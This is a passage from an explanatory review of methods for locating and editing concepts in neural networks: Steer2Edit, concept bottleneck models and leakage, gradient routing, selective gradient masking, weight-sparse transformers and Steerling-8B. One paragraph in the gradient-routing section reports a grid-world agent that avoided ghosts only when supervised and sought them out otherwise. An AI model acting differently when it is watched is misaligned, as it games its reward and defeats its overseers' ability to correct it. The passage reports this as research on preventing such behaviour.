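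This kind of localisation is more relevant to editing than causal tracing because it measures what a component adds in the direction the editor wants to change. Causal tracing measures whether restoring activations brings back an old answer.

Sun and colleagues compared their method with three forms of steering that don't select individual heads or neurons. When performance on other tasks was equal, their method beat the best of the three by an average of 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning. The edits for truthfulness were mostly in a few attention heads, while those for shorter reasoning were spread over MLP neurons in many layers. Consistent with this, the two steering methods that changed only one layer barely shortened the reasoning.

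*Steer2Edit* uses localisation and beat baselines that mostly ignore it, but localisation may not be the reason. The method also changes weights instead of activations and adjusts its effect to the input, and either difference could account for some of the gain. Sun and colleagues report that it works better with the penalty that leaves weakly matching components unedited, which is some evidence that being selective helps. A more direct test would make the same number of edits, with the same total size, to randomly chosen heads and neurons in the same layers. The corresponding baseline for ROME edits the same layer for every fact, and choosing the layer by causal tracing did not improve on it.

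## Can a network be trained so that a concept has one known place?

Before training a network, developers can choose which units should hold a concept. An editor then knows where to make a change without searching the finished network. But the change works fully only if the rest of the network gets the concept only from those units, which is harder to arrange.

### Naming the units in advance

A concept bottleneck model predicts a list of named concepts and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built such models from ordinary image networks. They resized one layer to have one unit per concept and added a training penalty for wrong concept predictions. One model graded arthritis in knee x-rays using ten concepts, such as narrowing of the joint space. Another chose among 200 bird species using 112 concepts,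 such as wing colour and beak shape.

Suppose that a model has to distinguish two red birds, the scarlet tanager, which has black wings, and the summer tanager, which has red ones:

scarlet tanager = 1 × (red body) + 2 × (black wings)

summer tanager = 1 × (red body) + 2 × (red wings)

For a scarlet tanager in evening light, the model predicts 0.9 for "red body", 0.4 for "black wings" and 0.6 for "red wings". The scarlet tanager scores 1.7 and the summer tanager 2.1, so the model wrongly answers summer tanager. A birdwatcher who can see that the wings are black sets "black wings" to 1 and "red wings" to 0. The scores become 2.9 and 0.9, so the model's answer changes to scarlet tanager.

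Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections using the labels in the dataset. On the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 of a grade, on a scale from 0 to 3. The bird models also became substantially more accurate, but this took several corrections, partly because the researchers chose at random which properties to correct.

The independent version of the model learns to name birds from the true concept labels, the sequential version learns to name them from the predicted concepts, and the joint version learns concepts and species together. The last column of the table gives results for new models trained on birds pasted onto a different kind of background for each species, then tested with the backgrounds switched.

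| Model | Wrong species | Wrong concepts | Wrong species after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3%, using a linear classifier | 62.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 3.1% | 48.2% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 3.4% | 49.6% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 3.4% | 48.2% |

The bottleneck therefore lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points on ordinary bird photographs but did not lower it on the x-rays. The bottleneck models performed better on new backgrounds, probably because several species share each concept, so each concept appears with more than one background. Corrections improved the independent version the most.

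Another network predicted the concepts as a side task and had the lowest error in identifying bird species, 16.2%. But correcting its concepts wouldn't change the species it predicts, because it doesn't use them to make that prediction.

### When a unit carries more than its name

In a bottleneck model, every output has to pass through the named units, so editing those units should affect every output. But a unit can also carry information beyond the concept it is named for, which researchers call leakage. For example, the "black wings" unit might produce 0.97 for a scarlet tanager and 0.91 for a crow. Both values correctly indicate black wings, but the readout can learn to separate the two birds at 0.94. If a birdwatcher then sets the unit to 1 to confirm that a crow has black wings, the model may answer "scarlet tanager".

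Koh and colleagues saw something similar in an x-ray model they had trained with far more weight on predicting the grade than on predicting the concepts. Replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased its error. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young", which helps it classify a person as male.

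Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes leakage about other concepts from leakage about the answer. The second kind occurs when

*I*(predicted concept; answer) > *I*(true concept; answer)

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) turns both kinds into scores. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies such scores to four designs, with one training run each. An ordinary bottleneck model scored 0.052 for leakage about the answer, and the worst design scored 0.108. The best scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore no use to an editor unless the model also depends on the concepts.

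The bird labels may encourage leakage. Each photograph originally had its own labels for 312 attributes, but the usual procedure replaces them with the majority vote for the species, as *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) explains. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) defends the vote because the original labels are noisy and voting improves accuracy. But if most photographs of a tanager species show red males, a yellowish female also gets the label "red body". A network can then score well by recognising the species first and reporting its usual colours, even when the photograph shows different ones.

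One remedy is to train the readout on the true labels, as in the independent version, so that it never learns to use the difference between 0.97 and 0.91. This works badly when the list of concepts is incomplete. For example, a model with no concept for scales will struggle to recognise reptiles. Espinosa Zarlenga reports that designs that limit leakage lose more accuracy on the bird data when fewer concepts are available.

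Developers can instead add a separate channel for whatever the concepts leave out. Koh and colleagues warn that developers then can't cleanly change one concept, because the channel may carry that concept too. Espinosa Zarlenga considers some leakage benign, as long as training also makes the model answer correctly when someone sets all its concepts to their true values.

That condition protects corrections, but rewiring is harder. When a person corrects a concept to its true value, any leaked information about the concept matches the correction. But if an experimenter changes "red light" to "green light", leaked information about the red light counteracts the edit, like the second copy of "red" in the driving network.

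### Choosing which weights learn from which data

Bottleneck models usually need a label for every concept on every training example. Gradient routing can work with labels for only some of the data. For each example, training calculates a gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply it by a mask that depends on the example. In the simplest case,

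change in a weight = −(step size) × (mask) × (gradient)

A mask of 1 allows the update and a mask of 0 blocks it. If images of red lights can update only the weights of ten chosen neurons, whatever the network learns from those images has to be stored in those weights.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuilds them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the rest. They then trained a new decoder on the last 16 numbers alone to check whether those numbers also held information about 0 to 4. The decoder could rebuild 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4, so the last 16 numbers held little information about those digits.

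In a language model with 303 million parameters, researchers routed the updates for predicting "California" through one coordinate of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. Raising the value of that coordinate then made the model write about California. But the output words most closely aligned with the coordinate also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the researchers had not routed. Their explanation is that once a unit is useful for related text, the model uses it there too, which leaves less error for learning the same feature elsewhere. This helps when labels are incomplete, but editing the "California" coordinate may also change what the model writes about Oregon.

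A network can also use the neurons reserved for a concept to process other text. In a larger model, the researchers routed 20 words, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the model's prediction error by 1.69 on text about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary text. The deletion harmed biology more than ordinary text only after the model was trained further on ordinary text. After the model had also retrained on two biology examples, its error was still 0.18 higher on biology but only 0.03 higher on ordinary text. The biology increase was still 0.17 when the 20 words were left out of the measurement, so the deletion affected more than those words.

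Gradient routing can also separate an agent's goals. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost on a small grid. The reward program could distinguish the two only when the agent was under supervision, and the agent could see when it was. Ordinary training produced an agent that avoided ghosts under supervision and went to nearby ones otherwise. With routing, labelled visits to diamonds and ghosts updated separate modules, and the researchers then ran only the diamond module. With 5% supervision, it performed about as well as the other methods did with 30%.

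### Spanish that nobody labelled

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking to remove a topic from a language model. They reserved one attention head and 64 MLP neurons in every layer for the topic. Training then treated three kinds of text differently:

- Text labelled as belonging to the topic updated only the reserved weights.
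- Text labelled as unrelated passed through the model with the reserved weights switched off, so the model learned to manage without them.
- Unlabelled text updated all the weights as usual.

Setting the reserved weights to zero at the end removes the topic.

To test the effect of missing labels, the researchers trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the topic to remove. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. If they had only filtered out the labelled Spanish, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens. This share, which measures how much Spanish the other weights learned, stayed at or below 2% even with 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower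 in larger models. Even without a mask, unlabelled Spanish mostly updated the reserved weights, apparently because those weights already handled Spanish.

They also removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters that they had trained on Wikipedia. The labels were imperfect because articles about other subjects also contain some biology. The edited model needed 350 steps of retraining to recover its knowledge of biology, as many as a model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model edited with RMU, an erasure method applied after training, needed only 50. Training the model so that biology could be removed took about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same performance on general text.

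Deleting the reserved weights raised the error on many biology words, which suggests that a wide range of outputs depended on those weights. But Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, and both models were tiny by current standards. They also deleted the reserved weights instead of connecting them to a new output. Deletion can work even if the weights store many biological facts mixed together, but replacing one fact with another requires finding that fact among the rest.

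### Leaving only one weight in a thousand

Developers can also make a network's concepts easier to find without deciding where they go. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

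They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of units, called a circuit, that could do the task while every other unit was held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on that circuit's task.

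The circuit for quotation marks is simple enough to describe in full. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening mark, whether single or double. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the place where the quotation has to close.

This looks like a concept with one known place, but its parts also do other things. The two neurons and the attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses only nine of them. Some units in the circuit had a single meaning across all the training text, but others did not. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several units. Editing the second neuron should therefore change the closing mark, but it might miss some outputs that depend on the kind of mark,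 or affect outputs that don't.

The researchers also carried edits over to an ordinary model. They trained a sparse model alongside it, with linear maps that translated between the two models' activations. After a double quotation mark, they changed the sparse model's signal to "single" and translated the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close with a single mark. A similar edit made it more likely to put a colon after "return True", though the effect was weaker.

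Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable models. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

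### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters and a concept layer just before its output. This is a company's account of its own product. Guide Labs used other models to label more than a trillion tokens of training text with over 33,000 concepts. The concept layer splits each activation vector *h* into three parts:

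*h* = (named concepts) + (unnamed concepts) + (remainder)

Each concept has its own direction, and the output weights are linear, so the score of every possible next word is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions. Suppose "cake" scores 5, and the named concept "dessert" contributes 2 of that. Removing that contribution lowers the score to 3.

This removes dessert from the answer only if the other two parts don't also carry it. To limit such leakage, Guide Labs often replaced predicted concepts with the labelled ones during training, especially at the start. It also penalised correlation between the named and unnamed parts, and randomly dropped the remainder so that the model would rely on it less. The penalty covers only linear correlation, so the unnamed part could still encode a named concept nonlinearly.

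Even a direct edit can have side effects. When Guide Labs subtracted the direction for publishing from the output, words such as "Publisher" became less likely, but unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely because their output vectors pointed partly in the opposite direction. The company now lowers only the scores of words that align with the concept.

The company says the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Since those models differ in other ways too, this doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts on performance. In a more direct comparison, models trained with the concept layer performed slightly worse than models trained without it, and the gap did not grow with scale.

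The layer comes after all the attention layers, so changing a concept there alters the word the model is about to write but not the activations that other positions use. The model could still use its earlier representation of dessert when it writes the next sentence. To steer the model, Guide Labs therefore also adds the concept's direction in earlier layers, where the exact sum no longer predicts the full effect. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 named French as the language of a passage but continued it in Spanish. Repeating it with Steerling-8B would be a good test of whether editing a named concept changes both the language the model names and the language it writes in.
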